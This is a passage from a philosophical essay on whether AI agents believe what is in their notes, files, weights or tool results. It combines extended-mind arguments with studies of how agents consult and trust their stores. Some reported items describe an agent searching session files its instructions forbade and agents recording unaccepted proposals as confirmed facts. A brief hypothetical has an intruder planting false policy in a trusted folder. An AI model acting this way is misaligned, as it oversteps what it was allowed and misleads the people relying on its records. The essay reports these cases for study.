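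One of these consequences is that a single belief could belong to two people. Suppose Otto lives with a twin, Ingo, who has the same illness, and they keep one notebook that both trust completely. Each entry would then be a belief of both twins. Ingo could find out what is in the notebook just as easily as Otto could, which conflicts with our usual view that each person has a special way of knowing his own mind. This arrangement could be routine for AI agents. If a hundred copies of the support agent shared one set of notes, they would all literally share each belief.

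Gertler also argues that the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of what Otto does. Clark and Chalmers point out that Twin Otto, whose notebook lists 51st Street, walks to a different place. But if Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. The belief he forms on reading sends him there, whatever is written on the page. It's debatable whether human action always works this way, but a language model works much the same way by design, since a file it hasn't read can't affect its reply.

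Clark and Chalmers reply that this view reduces the self to a bundle of passing states and threatens its continuity over time. Gertler compares the states to cars that belong together because they come from the same factory, even though the factory isn't a car. Similarly, a person's thoughts can belong together because one lasting organism produces them, even if nothing stored in that organism is strictly mental.

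This may explain why the thoughts belong to one person, but it would still require us to give up most of what we ordinarily call beliefs, including those in the head. Anyone who used the view to exclude the policy file would also have to exclude information stored in the model's weights. The agent would believe "60 days" only while using that information, so it would have had no belief about laptop returns before the customer asked. This is inconvenient for judging honesty, since we often want to know what a speaker believed before anyone asked.

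### Believing everything within reach

Palermos's worry about phones and websites, which Farkas discusses as "extending too far", is especially pressing for an agent with a search tool, because almost any claim appears somewhere on the web. Laptop buyers might have 14 days according to one page, 30 according to another and 90 according to a third, and the agent would seem to believe all three.

Weiskopf raises the same problem for an ordinary notebook. Suppose Otto has written on page 10 that the museum is on 53rd Street and on page 20 that the city has demolished it. If both entries are beliefs, it's unclear what we should expect him to do. The problem gets worse as a store of information grows, since its owner is more likely to forget that an earlier entry conflicts with a new one. Larger stores are also more useful, so the most useful ones would give their owners the most contradictory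 beliefs.

Most of the web fails the conditions of constant use and automatic endorsement, as the public page about returns did. An agent whose search returned three different limits would have to compare them before accepting one. In the blog discussion, Chalmers says the conditions aren't meant to be strictly necessary or sufficient, but failing too many of them strongly suggests that something isn't a belief. Aizawa asks in the same discussion about Dotto, a man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees faces, although they are always right. Weiskopf suggests that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them, because he doesn't endorse what he remembers. Similarly, an agent that has read search results but treats them as unconfirmed doesn't yet believe them.

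The conditions help less with contradictions in a store that the agent trusts. Suppose the shop's policy folder contains both last year's returns policy, which says 30 days, and this year's, which says 14. The agent always searches the folder before answering and accepts whichever version comes up first. Both files meet the conditions of use, access and endorsement, because the conditions apply to one piece of information at a time, so the agent would believe both figures. We could require it to endorse each figure while aware of the other, but that would add something like Weiskopf's integration.

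People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs too, and models of the mind as fragmented allow for this. But Weiskopf's examples are contradictions that anyone would notice if the entries were side by side. People usually notice such contradictions in their own beliefs, whereas the agent may do so only if someone keeps the folder in order.

Gertler extends the objection with the case of Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon is always present, Elsa has immediate access to whatever it puts in her mind, and she can't help accepting it. In one version she agreed in advance to let the demon choose her beliefs, so on Gertler's reading the case meets all four conditions. By those conditions the demon would be part of Elsa's mind, though she would surely consider it outside her.

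An AI agent could be in a somewhat similar position if its developer told it to trust the policy folder and an intruder then planted a false limit there. Clark and Chalmers could accept that the agent believes the false limit, much as a person can have beliefs that someone implanted by tampering with her memory. But it's strange to say that the agent believes it before opening the file. It seems more accurate to say that the intruder has set the agent up to form a false belief when it reads the file.

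### The model and the system that checks

These arguments support some limit on what counts as the agent's beliefs, but they don't show that only what is inside the model counts. The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives a reason to look beyond the model in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan imagines a simple question-answering system called BOT, which correctly says that Burundi is south of Rwanda. We might casually say that BOT knew this, but the bare model inside it only predicts which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is.

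It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. Shanahan thinks BOT doesn't, because having beliefs about the world requires being able to update them in light of evidence from it. A system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and used what it found to correct the model would be a better candidate. Shanahan urges caution even then, because such a system would be very different from a person who shares a world and a language with other people.

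In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the argument is about when it's appropriate to use the word "belief", and isn't meant to settle what beliefs ultimately are. The word becomes gradually more apt from the bare model to a chatbot, then to systems that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally to robots. To illustrate the word's original use, Shanahan describes someone who wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks inside, and reports back, and a simple chatbot can't do anything like this.

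Shanahan was writing about earlier systems, but AI agents now routinely open files and run code, which the model can't do without the harness. If being able to find things out is part of what makes something a believer, then the whole agent is a better candidate than the model alone, because the model alone lacks much of what makes it reasonable to speak of beliefs.

That doesn't mean the agent believes whatever it could find out. The person who can walk over to the pot doesn't believe it is full until she has looked or has some other reason to think so. Similarly, the support agent could have checked the returns policy, but it hadn't when it told the customer "60 days".

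## The view that belief comes in degrees and depends on the purpose

Most of the arguments so far are meant to settle whether the agent believes that the limit is 30 days. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that some questions like this have no yes-or-no answer, even when we know everything relevant about the believer.

Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if she finds none. Schwitzgebel uses the term "dispositional stereotype" for such a cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel. On his view, to believe something is just to match its stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

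Some failures to match don't count against a belief. Joe may keep quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. But if he tells a guest that he has no beer, and he isn't lying, under pressure or confused about the question, we would conclude that he doesn't realize it is there. The laptop agent is in much the same position, since nothing stopped it from opening the returns policy.

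Other people match a stereotype only in part. Ellen, who took Spanish in high school, sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to men. It's fair to say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but misleading if we want to know whether she'll make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. She is quite confident each time, so she isn't just unsure. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about what she really believes, and no place in her head where the answer might be stored.

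### The agent's dispositions

Schwitzgebel was writing about people, but we can describe the support agent in the same way. The story doesn't specify the agent's habits, so suppose that it usually relies on whatever is in its context. Suppose also that it opens its notes and the returns policy before drafting a refund, but not before answering a question, and that it doesn't search the web before doing either.

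| Disposition that goes with believing the limit is 30 days | Open file | Unopened file, dropped file, old note, false report | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "30 days" when a customer asks | Usually, despite this slip | No | No |
| Corrects a colleague who says 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Picks 30 when offered a choice between 30 and 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Works out that a laptop delivered on March 2 is due back by April 1 | Yes | No | No |
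| Applies the 30-day limit when drafting a refund | Yes | Yes, after opening the file or note | No |
| Feels surprised to hear "60 days" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The agent with the open file comes close to believing that the limit is 30 days, while the agent with the web page has none of the dispositions we can check. The four cases in the middle column are in between, but much nearer to not believing, because telling people the limit is more central to the belief than getting one kind of paperwork right. Schwitzgebel describes a similar pattern in a driver who always turns into her driveway correctly but couldn't tell anyone how far to turn the wheel.

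Ordinary forgetting looks different. Schwitzgebel expects that he could pick an old phone number out of a list long after losing the ability to recall it. The agent can't do this with the figure in the unopened file, because it has no memory of it, so it would pick 60. The same is true of the dropped file, unless a summary kept the figure.

Surprisingly, the old note and the unopened file count equally as belief on this view, although the agent wrote the note and has never seen the file. Schwitzgebel holds that a person's beliefs depend on what she is disposed to do, think and feel from now on, regardless of how she came to be that way. That conflicts with Audi's distinction and with Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, both of which favor the note. It also seems to count too much as belief, because a new employee who always reads the policy before drafting a refund would partly believe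 the limit before she had ever seen it.

### Are the dispositions the belief, or only its effects?

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) object that Schwitzgebel confuses a belief with what it causes. In their view, beliefs are information, and what people do with information depends on everything else they think and want. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates did. One person who believes it is 6:30 a.m. gets out of bed, while another goes back under the covers. Believing that Napoleon died on St. Helena has hardly any typical effects, except perhaps in a quiz. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's account to defining the distance between two places by how long it would take to travel between them in various ways.

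The objection applies to the table too. An agent that believes the limit is 30 days might still accept a returned laptop on day 45 because the manager told it to be generous. Another might say "60 days" to make a sale.

A reply can draw on Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, which lets a definition of belief mention other mental states. The description of a disposition can then include a desire. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there *if she wants one*. Moore and Botterill think these conditions would multiply without end, because people's desires and situations vary so much. But a support agent has a narrow job. If its standing instructions tell it to inform customers correctly and follow the policy, its aims hardly change between conversations, and a short list of dispositions can describe the agent fairly well. This doesn't show that the dispositions are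 the belief, and Moore and Botterill could still treat them as evidence of it.

Schwitzgebel and Moore and Botterill also explain in-between cases differently. Suppose Ben receives an email telling him that a bridge on his commute has closed. He complains to his wife and plans another route, but the next morning he drives toward the bridge as usual. On Schwitzgebel's account, Ben partly matches the stereotype for believing that the bridge is closed. Moore and Botterill suggest that he had stored the news but failed to access it while half asleep, so an old belief or a habit took over. Someone who had never stored the news might take the same road for a different reason.

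This restores the difference between the note and the unopened file. The note is like Ben's email because the agent recorded "30 days" and then used the older figure in its weights. With the unopened file, the agent never recorded the figure. But the comparison works only if the agent's notes count as its own storage, as Ben's memory counts as his, and critics of extended belief deny that the notes count this way.

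It is also uncertain how stable an AI agent's dispositions are. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about robust dispositions to act inconclusive. If an agent's answers change with small changes in wording, it may have no settled dispositions to compare with the stereotype.

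### Which information is available for which task

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing a mind by what information is available to it for each task, rather than by a single list of beliefs. The news about the bridge was available to Ben for talking to his wife but not for driving to work. We can show this for an AI agent in an access table.

The table below compares the careful agent, which usually opens the relevant policy but did not this time, with the careless agent, which answers nearly everything from its weights. Neither has opened the returns policy before the task begins. The entries are invented, and a developer would have to run an agent on each task many times to get real ones.

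| Task | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 60 days | 60 days |
| Answering after one tool call that opens the policy | 30 days | 30 days |
| Drafting a refund | 30 days, because it opens the policy first | 60 days, because it works from its weights |
| Being asked "Are you sure?" | 30 days, because it checks | 60 days, because it repeats its answer without checking |

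The agents give the same answer when they reply at once, so a customer who asks one quick question can't tell them apart. They also give the same answer after a tool call that opens the policy, but this shows very little about either of them, because the call supplies the figure, just as opening the letter from the bank tells the woman her balance. How they handle refunds and follow-up questions reveals more, because each agent then has to decide for itself whether to check the policy.

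An access table doesn't show which tasks an agent has to get right to count as believing something. A manager deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds cares most about how it drafts them, and could reasonably say that the careful agent knows the limit. Someone studying its quick replies could just as reasonably say that it doesn't.

### Quasi-beliefs and the conversation thread

Chalmers has suggested a way to discuss these questions without first deciding whether language models really believe anything. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret it as behaving like something with that belief, whether or not it has the belief in any deeper sense. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that an apartment has a certain layout. By this standard, the laptop agent clearly quasi-believes "60 days" when it answers the customer. Whether it also quasi-believes "30 days" depends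 on how much of its other behavior we take into account, so the term doesn't settle the question about stores.

It also matters what has the quasi-beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk for the Simons Foundation, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why Chalmers rejects the alternatives:

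- **The model.** It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
- **The hardware.** Computers in New York, Texas and California may each handle part of one conversation, and a single computer may handle many conversations at once.
- **One model running through one conversation, on whatever hardware.** A service may switch models partway through, and Chalmers wants an entity that lasts for the whole conversation.

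A thread is a series of these running models, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before it. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though many computers run it.

Text in the conversation carries over from one message to the next. If the customer mentions that her laptop arrived on March 2 and the agent uses that date five messages later, it's natural to say the agent formed a belief about the date. The policy in the open file can play the same role as long as the harness keeps it in the context.

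The contents of an unopened file could still be among a thread's beliefs, even though the thread doesn't contain the file. Chalmers's claim about threads concerns which thing is the believer, while *The Extended Mind* is about where a believer's beliefs can be. Someone could accept both and say that if a thread constantly consults a trusted folder, some of its beliefs are in that folder, as some of Otto's are in his notebook.

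The old note has a weaker claim to count as a belief than it seemed to have, because the agent wrote it last week in another conversation. If each conversation is a separate thread, today's quasi-agent never accepted the figure and only inherited the note from an earlier quasi-agent. The note then fails the condition of earlier endorsement, which it seemed to meet easily when we thought of the agent as one lasting thing. A line about laptops preserves very little of last week's conversation, so it is doubtful that such notes join all the conversations into one long thread.

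Beckmann and Butlin object that a thread can pass on the words of a conversation without passing on anything like a state of mind. As a model reads, it builds internal states that guide what it writes next, and a different model can't use them. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it began the line, which ended with that word. If another model had taken over after the first two words, "His hunger", it would have had to form its own plan from the text, and might have ended with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin think that a conversation that switches models in this way probably contains one mind after another. They don't think a change of hardware has the same effect, because the same model rebuilds nearly the same states when it rereads the text.

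Suppose the shop's software switches models between two of the customer's messages. The figure of 60 came from the first model's weights, so the second might give 14 or 90 if it didn't look anything up. But if the agent had opened the policy earlier and the text was still in the context, "30 days" would be available to both models. Within a thread, a fact in the context can therefore be more secure than one in any single model's weights. Beckmann and Butlin would still see this as two minds that had read the same policy.

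In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that one mind can survive such a switch. They place this mind in a character that emerges from the exchange between the user and one or more models, and they think the context records its mental states. Their argument relies on interpretationism, and their test for whether something has mental states is whether attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust prediction of its behavior. They don't try to prove interpretationism, only to show that it makes minds of this kind plausible.

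By this test, Wilson, the volleyball that the stranded man in the film *Cast Away* treats as a friend, has no mind. If two castaways separately tried to predict Wilson's behavior from his supposed thoughts, they would have no reason to agree, because a volleyball never does anything that could show their predictions to be wrong. But two people talking to a chatbot can check their predictions against what it says next.

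What the agent has already said matters a great deal here, because once it has told the customer "60 days", she can predict that it will probably also tell her day 45 is fine. The policy file counts as part of what the agent believes only if mentioning it improves such predictions. It makes no difference for the careless agent, which won't open the file, but for the careful agent it helps predict what will happen when the customer asks for a refund, so there is some reason to include it. Text in the context doesn't count automatically either. In the case where the file was open, the context contained "30 days", but anyone who relied on that to predict the agent's reply would have been wrong.

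### Choosing the purpose

If what an agent believes depends on why we are asking, someone with a stake in the answer can choose the purpose that suits them. The shop might advertise that its agent knows every store policy because it can open all the files. When the customer complains that the agent misled her, the shop might say that the agent answered in good faith because, for the purpose of a quick chat, it believed the limit was 60 days.

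Schwitzgebel would say that the purpose changes only how we describe the believer. A child has memorized that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say she believes it when we're predicting her score on a quiz about dates, and hesitate to say so in other contexts. Her state of mind is the same either way. Similarly, the shop can change its description of the agent, but not how the agent behaves in each row of the access table. If an investigator tested the agent and published the whole table, it would be harder to mislead people, but anyone judging the agent's honesty would still have to decide which rows matter.

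A better reply is to fix the purpose in advance, according to what the listener relies on. The customer wants to know the deadline for returning the laptop. If the agent says "60 days", she relies on it to apply a 60-day limit, and she can reasonably expect it to do so. Schwitzgebel observes that our everyday dealings depend on people matching the stereotypes for their beliefs, and that we pressure them to do so.

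The careful agent would open the policy and draft her refund under the 30-day limit, so for her purpose it doesn't fully believe what it told her, even if its reply was sincere at the time. The careless agent would apply a 60-day limit throughout, so it does believe what it told her. As with extended belief, the agent with better habits looks less honest, which is a good reason not to judge agents by their beliefs alone.

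The shop could still try to weaken this standard by claiming that customers treat its chat as rough guidance. But other people can check that claim, for example by finding out how many customers confirm an answer before acting on it. Different listeners may also rely on different things, so someone has to set the purpose for each kind of use before a dispute arises, just as the designers of an honesty test have to decide beforehand what to compare an agent's statements with. If customers rely on the agent to have read the policy before it answers, it lets them down by not reading it, whatever it believes.

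## Whether agents consult and trust their stores

The careful and careless agents are invented, but researchers have measured what real agents do with their stores. These measurements bear on two of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, constant use and automatic endorsement. An agent can meet one without the other, for example by rarely opening its files but believing whatever it finds in them. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember long conversations, counts failures to read stored information separately from failures to use it. A failure to read is evidence against constant use, while a failure to use what was read may be evidence against automatic endorsement, depending on why it happened.

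### How often agents look

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a programming task in a large existing codebase for 114 turns without opening its store. The store held four notes relevant to the task, such as where to find certain code, and the agent's instructions encouraged it to use the store. In two other runs, the harness automatically put an index of the notes into the context. One of those agents immediately opened all three notes in the index, and the other searched the store within about 17 seconds.

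By the condition of constant use, the agent that never looked at its notes didn't believe what was in them. But this was a single run, and Saha develops the memory software that the experiment tested. The agent also completed the task without the notes, probably because it could learn the same things by reading the code, whereas Otto has no second source for the museum's address.

In another experiment, Saha gave an agent running a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a file of ten made-up facts, deleted the file, and repeatedly made the harness replace the conversation with a summary. The facts were missing from 106 of 108 summaries. By the end, the agent was searching the harness's session files on disk to recover them, although its instructions forbade this. It had a signal that information was missing, which the laptop agent lacks because its weights readily supply "60 days".

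A model may not search even when it seems to notice that it lacks information. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models a web search tool and 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about general knowledge and half were about news from two days in November 2025, which was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and got 38 out of 39 right when it did. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times.

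The models had different instructions, which may explain part of this contrast. Mistral Small was told to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a programming error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving that instruction. The search data for two other products were unusable.

The wording of a question also affected how often the models searched. When a news question contained a hint about time, such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time. Their rates fell to between 77% and 82% without a hint, and Mistral Small's fell from 34% to 2%. The question "How long do I have to return a laptop?" contains no such hint, though a shop can change its returns period at any time.

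Mainen also ran the lookup test with content the weights might already contain. The model was again GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old, and the store held random strings, numbers or encyclopedia facts. A one-level index showed the model which page covered which items, while a two-level index required it to choose a section and then a page within it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

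| Content | 200 items, one-level index | 200 items, two-level index | 500 items, one-level index | 500 items, two-level index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 94% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia facts | 100% | 27% | 90% | 43% |

With the two-level index, accuracy on encyclopedia facts was 90% for 100 items but 27% for 200. In the median trial at 200 items, the model read no pages. Mainen attributes this to the model recognizing the subjects and generating answers from its weights instead of following the lookup steps.

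This is weaker evidence that agents ignore their stores than it first appears. Of the 30 trials with 200 items, 8 were correct and the other 22 ran out of their budget of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before finishing, so none of the failures was a confident false answer. The same model got every 200-item trial right with the one-level index, so familiar content wasn't enough to make it skip the store.

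The number test suggests the same thing. Its entries had the form "Item 247: 247", so the model could easily have guessed the answer, but it read exactly one page each time. It seems to have gone wrong only when the content was familiar and the procedure was longer. Mainen repeated only the random-string test with a newer model, GPT-5.4, so we don't know whether newer models have the same trouble with familiar facts.

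*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even when they could answer directly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes a similar preference for tools, but its experiments cover only models that run Python code to solve mathematics problems. Running a calculation is different from consulting a record, so this finding is little evidence about whether agents use a store constantly, though it suggests that they have no general reluctance to use tools.

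### What gets an agent to look

Developers can load information into an agent's context instead of relying on the model to look it up. *Memorix* (2026) describes two kinds of files that agents commonly use. The harness puts rule files into the context in full before the agent starts work. For skill files, which explain how to do particular tasks, it supplies only names and short descriptions, and the agent opens a file when it judges the file relevant. The shop's returns policy would always be in the context if it were a rule file, but the agent might not open it for months if it were a skill file.

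The security-alert experiment by Khan and Lipizzi shows what happens when a harness consults a store less often. Slower lookups left time for fewer checks, and the agent repeated steadily more of its earlier work:

| Added delay per lookup | Repeated investigations out of 12, GPT-5 nano | Repeated investigations out of 12, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 milliseconds | 1.4 | 1.6 |
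| 30 milliseconds | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 milliseconds | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 milliseconds | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These averages over five sets of alerts show how much the agent's behavior depended on the store, but not how often a model would choose to consult it, since the code made every check.

In another of their tasks, the model chose when to use its store. A user planning a trip mentioned five constraints early on, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. By then the context held only the last four messages, which didn't include the constraints. Across 20 runs with four GPT-5 models, the agents saved between 7 and 17 items each but read the store exactly once per run. The models' average recall ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 of the five constraints.

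An agent that reads its store once per conversation is very unlike Otto, who rarely acts without his notebook. But the agents were mostly following their instructions. Khan and Lipizzi had told them to call the recall tool when the user asked for earlier information, and the user asked only once. The missing constraints were all in the store, but a read returned at most eight items, and the agents had saved several copies of the same constraints. When Khan and Lipizzi added code that blocked duplicate notes, the agents recalled all five constraints in 18 of 20 new runs, though they were still instructed to read only when asked.

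Different instructions can produce something much closer to Otto's habit. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports on agents that played 25 games, with a memory store for each game and instructions to recall relevant information before deciding what to do. In every game they won, they made at least one deliberate recall per decision. Consulting a store because of instructions can still count as reliance, since Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns whether Otto consults his notebook, not why he does, which is his illness.

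Examples in an agent's context can also change how often it checks what is stored. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where their earlier experience was out of date, and measured how often an agent, after first saving something, read back what was actually stored. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves did this in 30% of runs and had a success rate of 46%. When the researchers instead wrote a history of the earlier task that included such a check, agents read back in 84% of runs and had a success rate of 88%. With a written history that left out the check, the figures were 17% and 58%.

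The condition of constant use applies to the whole agent, including its harness and instructions, rather than to a model such as Claude Sonnet 5 alone. The same model may consult its store nearly always in one product and almost never in another. A developer who changes a line of the instructions may therefore change which files count as the agent's beliefs.

### Whether agents act on what they retrieve

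Agents mostly accept retrieved information when nothing competes with it. In the trip-planning runs, the agent's reply included every constraint that the single read returned. Mainen shuffled the index of a store of 500 random strings so that it pointed to the wrong pages. The model still followed the index, didn't find the item on the page it gave, and had to search the other pages. Accuracy fell from 94% to 58%.

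Results are worse when a store contains both an old fact and its replacement. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user stated a fact in one session, such as the amount of a partial refund, and changed it in a later one. The agent then had to act on the latest value. With GPT-4.1 mini and a vector store, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

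In the other 25 episodes, the right value was already in the context, so the agent hadn't failed to look it up. These episodes resemble the case of the open file, where the agent says "60 days" with the policy in front of it. But they don't clearly show that the agent distrusted its store, because the retrieved text could contain both the old and new values with nothing to show which was more recent. An agent that acted on the old value still took an entry in its store as true, but it was the wrong entry. Otto would have the same trouble if his notebook contained contradictory entries.

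The figure of 25 is also probably a little too high, because the scoring software looked for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and could miss a value the agent had reformatted. A person who checked 100 episodes disagreed with the software about 7, and in all 7 the agent had used a value the software missed.

Agents did better when their stores replaced old facts with new ones. Across three models and three kinds of work, they completed 70% to 100% of the tasks that involved updated facts when the store overwrote the old value, and 30% to 95% when it kept both values and relied on search. In customer support, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 completed 100% when the store overwrote old values and 75% when it kept both. When an agent seems unwilling to use its memory, the fault may therefore lie in how developers organized that memory.

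Claude Opus 4.8 showed something closer to real distrust. Mishra and Mishra gave it full transcripts of the earlier sessions, but it completed only 75% of the updated-fact tasks in customer support, while the three main models completed all of them. In the failures, it quoted the refund amount it had agreed to but declined to pay. It said the record contained only its own messages repeating what the customer had said, and it asked for a supervisor's approval.

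This is much like Otto's situation once he suspects that someone has altered his notebook. If Opus 4.8 doubted the amount in its record, then under the condition of automatic endorsement it didn't believe that amount, even though it could recite it. But it may have believed that it had agreed to the amount and doubted only that anyone had authorized the payment. The evidence comes from 50 episodes in each memory arrangement, all in customer support, so it is too limited to show how common such caution is.

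An agent has good reason to be wary of its own notes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the remembered proposals that the user had never accepted, the agents had recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Suppose the shop's agent suggests a 45-day limit for one customer, the manager never replies, and the agent records that they agreed on 45 days. This note records an agreement that never happened, even though the agent's own notes seemed to meet the condition of earlier endorsement easily. If the agent trusts its notes automatically, it will treat its own suggestion as shop policy.

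### When a tool contradicts the weights

In the laptop case, the weights yield 60 days and the file gives 30. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tests which source a model follows in such a conflict, using 542 factual questions with known answers. Each model first answered without any tool, then answered the same question again after seeing a tool result that had deliberately been made either right or wrong. For example, one model correctly answered that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*, but changed its answer to McLean Stevenson after seeing a tool result that named him.

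The main results come from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| The model's own answer | The tool's answer | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept their own right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Gave the tool's right answer in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's wrong answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

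A larger model with 70 billion weights followed the tool similarly, keeping its own right answer 21% of the time and accepting a right answer from the tool 96% of the time. If the laptop agent behaved like these models, it would very probably have said "30 days" after opening the policy, so its mistake was failing to open it.

The models in this test also come close to endorsing tool results automatically. Two people read 120 responses in which a model had seen a wrong tool result, and found none that mentioned the disagreement. But the prompt discouraged checking by saying that the model couldn't call the tool again.

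It's also unclear whether the models came to believe the tool's answers or just repeated them. Varlamov and colleagues examined the internal activity of three models as they were about to answer. In the Llama and Gemma models, but not in the Qwen model, the model's own earlier answer was usually still at or near the top of the candidates, even when the model went on to give the tool's answer. The Llama and Gemma models may be somewhat like a person with a fragmented mind, who still has the old answer available while acting on the new one. Varlamov and colleagues caution that none of their methods gives direct access to what a model believes.

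Instructions shifted the balance, but usually at a cost. These were the effects on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four small models:

- A warning that tool outputs may be wrong made it keep its own right answer more often, by 13 percentage points. It also followed right tool results less often, by 7 points.
- An instruction to trust its own knowledge whenever it was confident had larger effects, of 32 and 9 points.
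- An instruction to point out any disagreement, and to answer "unknown" if it couldn't tell which side was right, cut its use of right tool results from 88% to 24%.

How the information was presented also mattered. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong answer as a passage from a document search, Llama repeated it 11 points less often and Qwen 35 points less often. The other models showed no clear change. So a shop's agent might trust the same figure more when it comes from a database tool than from a search of the policy folder.

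An earlier study found models much more evenly divided between tools and memory. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven models answer questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, once from memory alone and once using only tools. When the two answers differed, they asked the model to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o preferred the tool in 41.7% of cases where its memory was right, and preferred its memory in 41.9% of cases where the tool was right. DeepSeek-V3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were similarly balanced. Three weaker models almost never preferred the tool when their memory was right. Warning the models to watch for misinformation lowered the share of questions that produced a conflict by only 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points.

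These figures deserve less weight here. Cheng and colleagues define them as rates within certain kinds of conflict but elsewhere describe them as shares of all the model's outputs, so it's unclear what they measure. Many of the study's questions were also problems a model can reason through, which gives it a reason to stand by its own answer. An agent can't work out how long a particular shop accepts returns by reasoning, so the *MemToC* questions, which ask for facts that someone has to look up or remember, are a closer match.

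### Comparing agents with Otto and with people

The agents most like Otto are those whose instructions or code make them consult a store before every decision. The game-playing agents did this because they were instructed to, and the alert-sorting agent had to do it when its store was fast. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also consulted the web regularly for recent news, but there are other reasons not to count what is on the web as their beliefs. The agent least like Otto is the programming agent that didn't open its notes for 114 turns.

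Overall, agents seem more likely to trust what they retrieve than to retrieve it. That favors Audi's description of the unopened file as something the agent is disposed to believe but doesn't believe yet.

People also use their memories unevenly, so it may seem unfair to demand more of agents. Ben drove toward a bridge he knew was closed, and we don't conclude that he never believed the news. Khan and Lipizzi estimate that if people spent a tenth of their time on memory, they could manage only about 0.6 to 2 lookups per step of deliberate thought. Few human beliefs could meet a standard that required an agent to consult every relevant file before every statement. An occasional lapse shouldn't count against an agent any more than it does against Ben.

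But human memories often come to mind uninvited, an advantage that most stores lack. Saha cites research in which people recorded their memories in daily life, and uninvited memories outnumbered deliberate recall by about two to one. When Inga hears about the exhibition, she doesn't have to decide whether to check her memory for the museum's address, whereas an agent usually has to decide to open a file unless the harness supplies the contents at the right moment. Saha concludes that a store works as memory when the harness delivers its contents, and as a reference document when the agent has to look them up.

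That standard is too strict for anyone who accepts the case of Otto, since he has to look things up too. Reaching for his notebook without thinking makes him more like Inga. Saha's own system falls short in another way, because each note is delivered with a label saying that it is the work of an AI session and that no human has endorsed it, along with instructions to verify it. These precautions are sensible, but they discourage the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers require.

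It would be fairer to compare how often stored information affects what a person or agent does when it is relevant, whether or not they had to look it up. A clerk who learned the returns policy but forgets it with one customer in twenty still believes it. If she never applied it, we would doubt that she believed it, even if she had once memorized it. None of these studies gave people and agents the same tasks, so they don't show how an agent's lapses compare with a typical person's.

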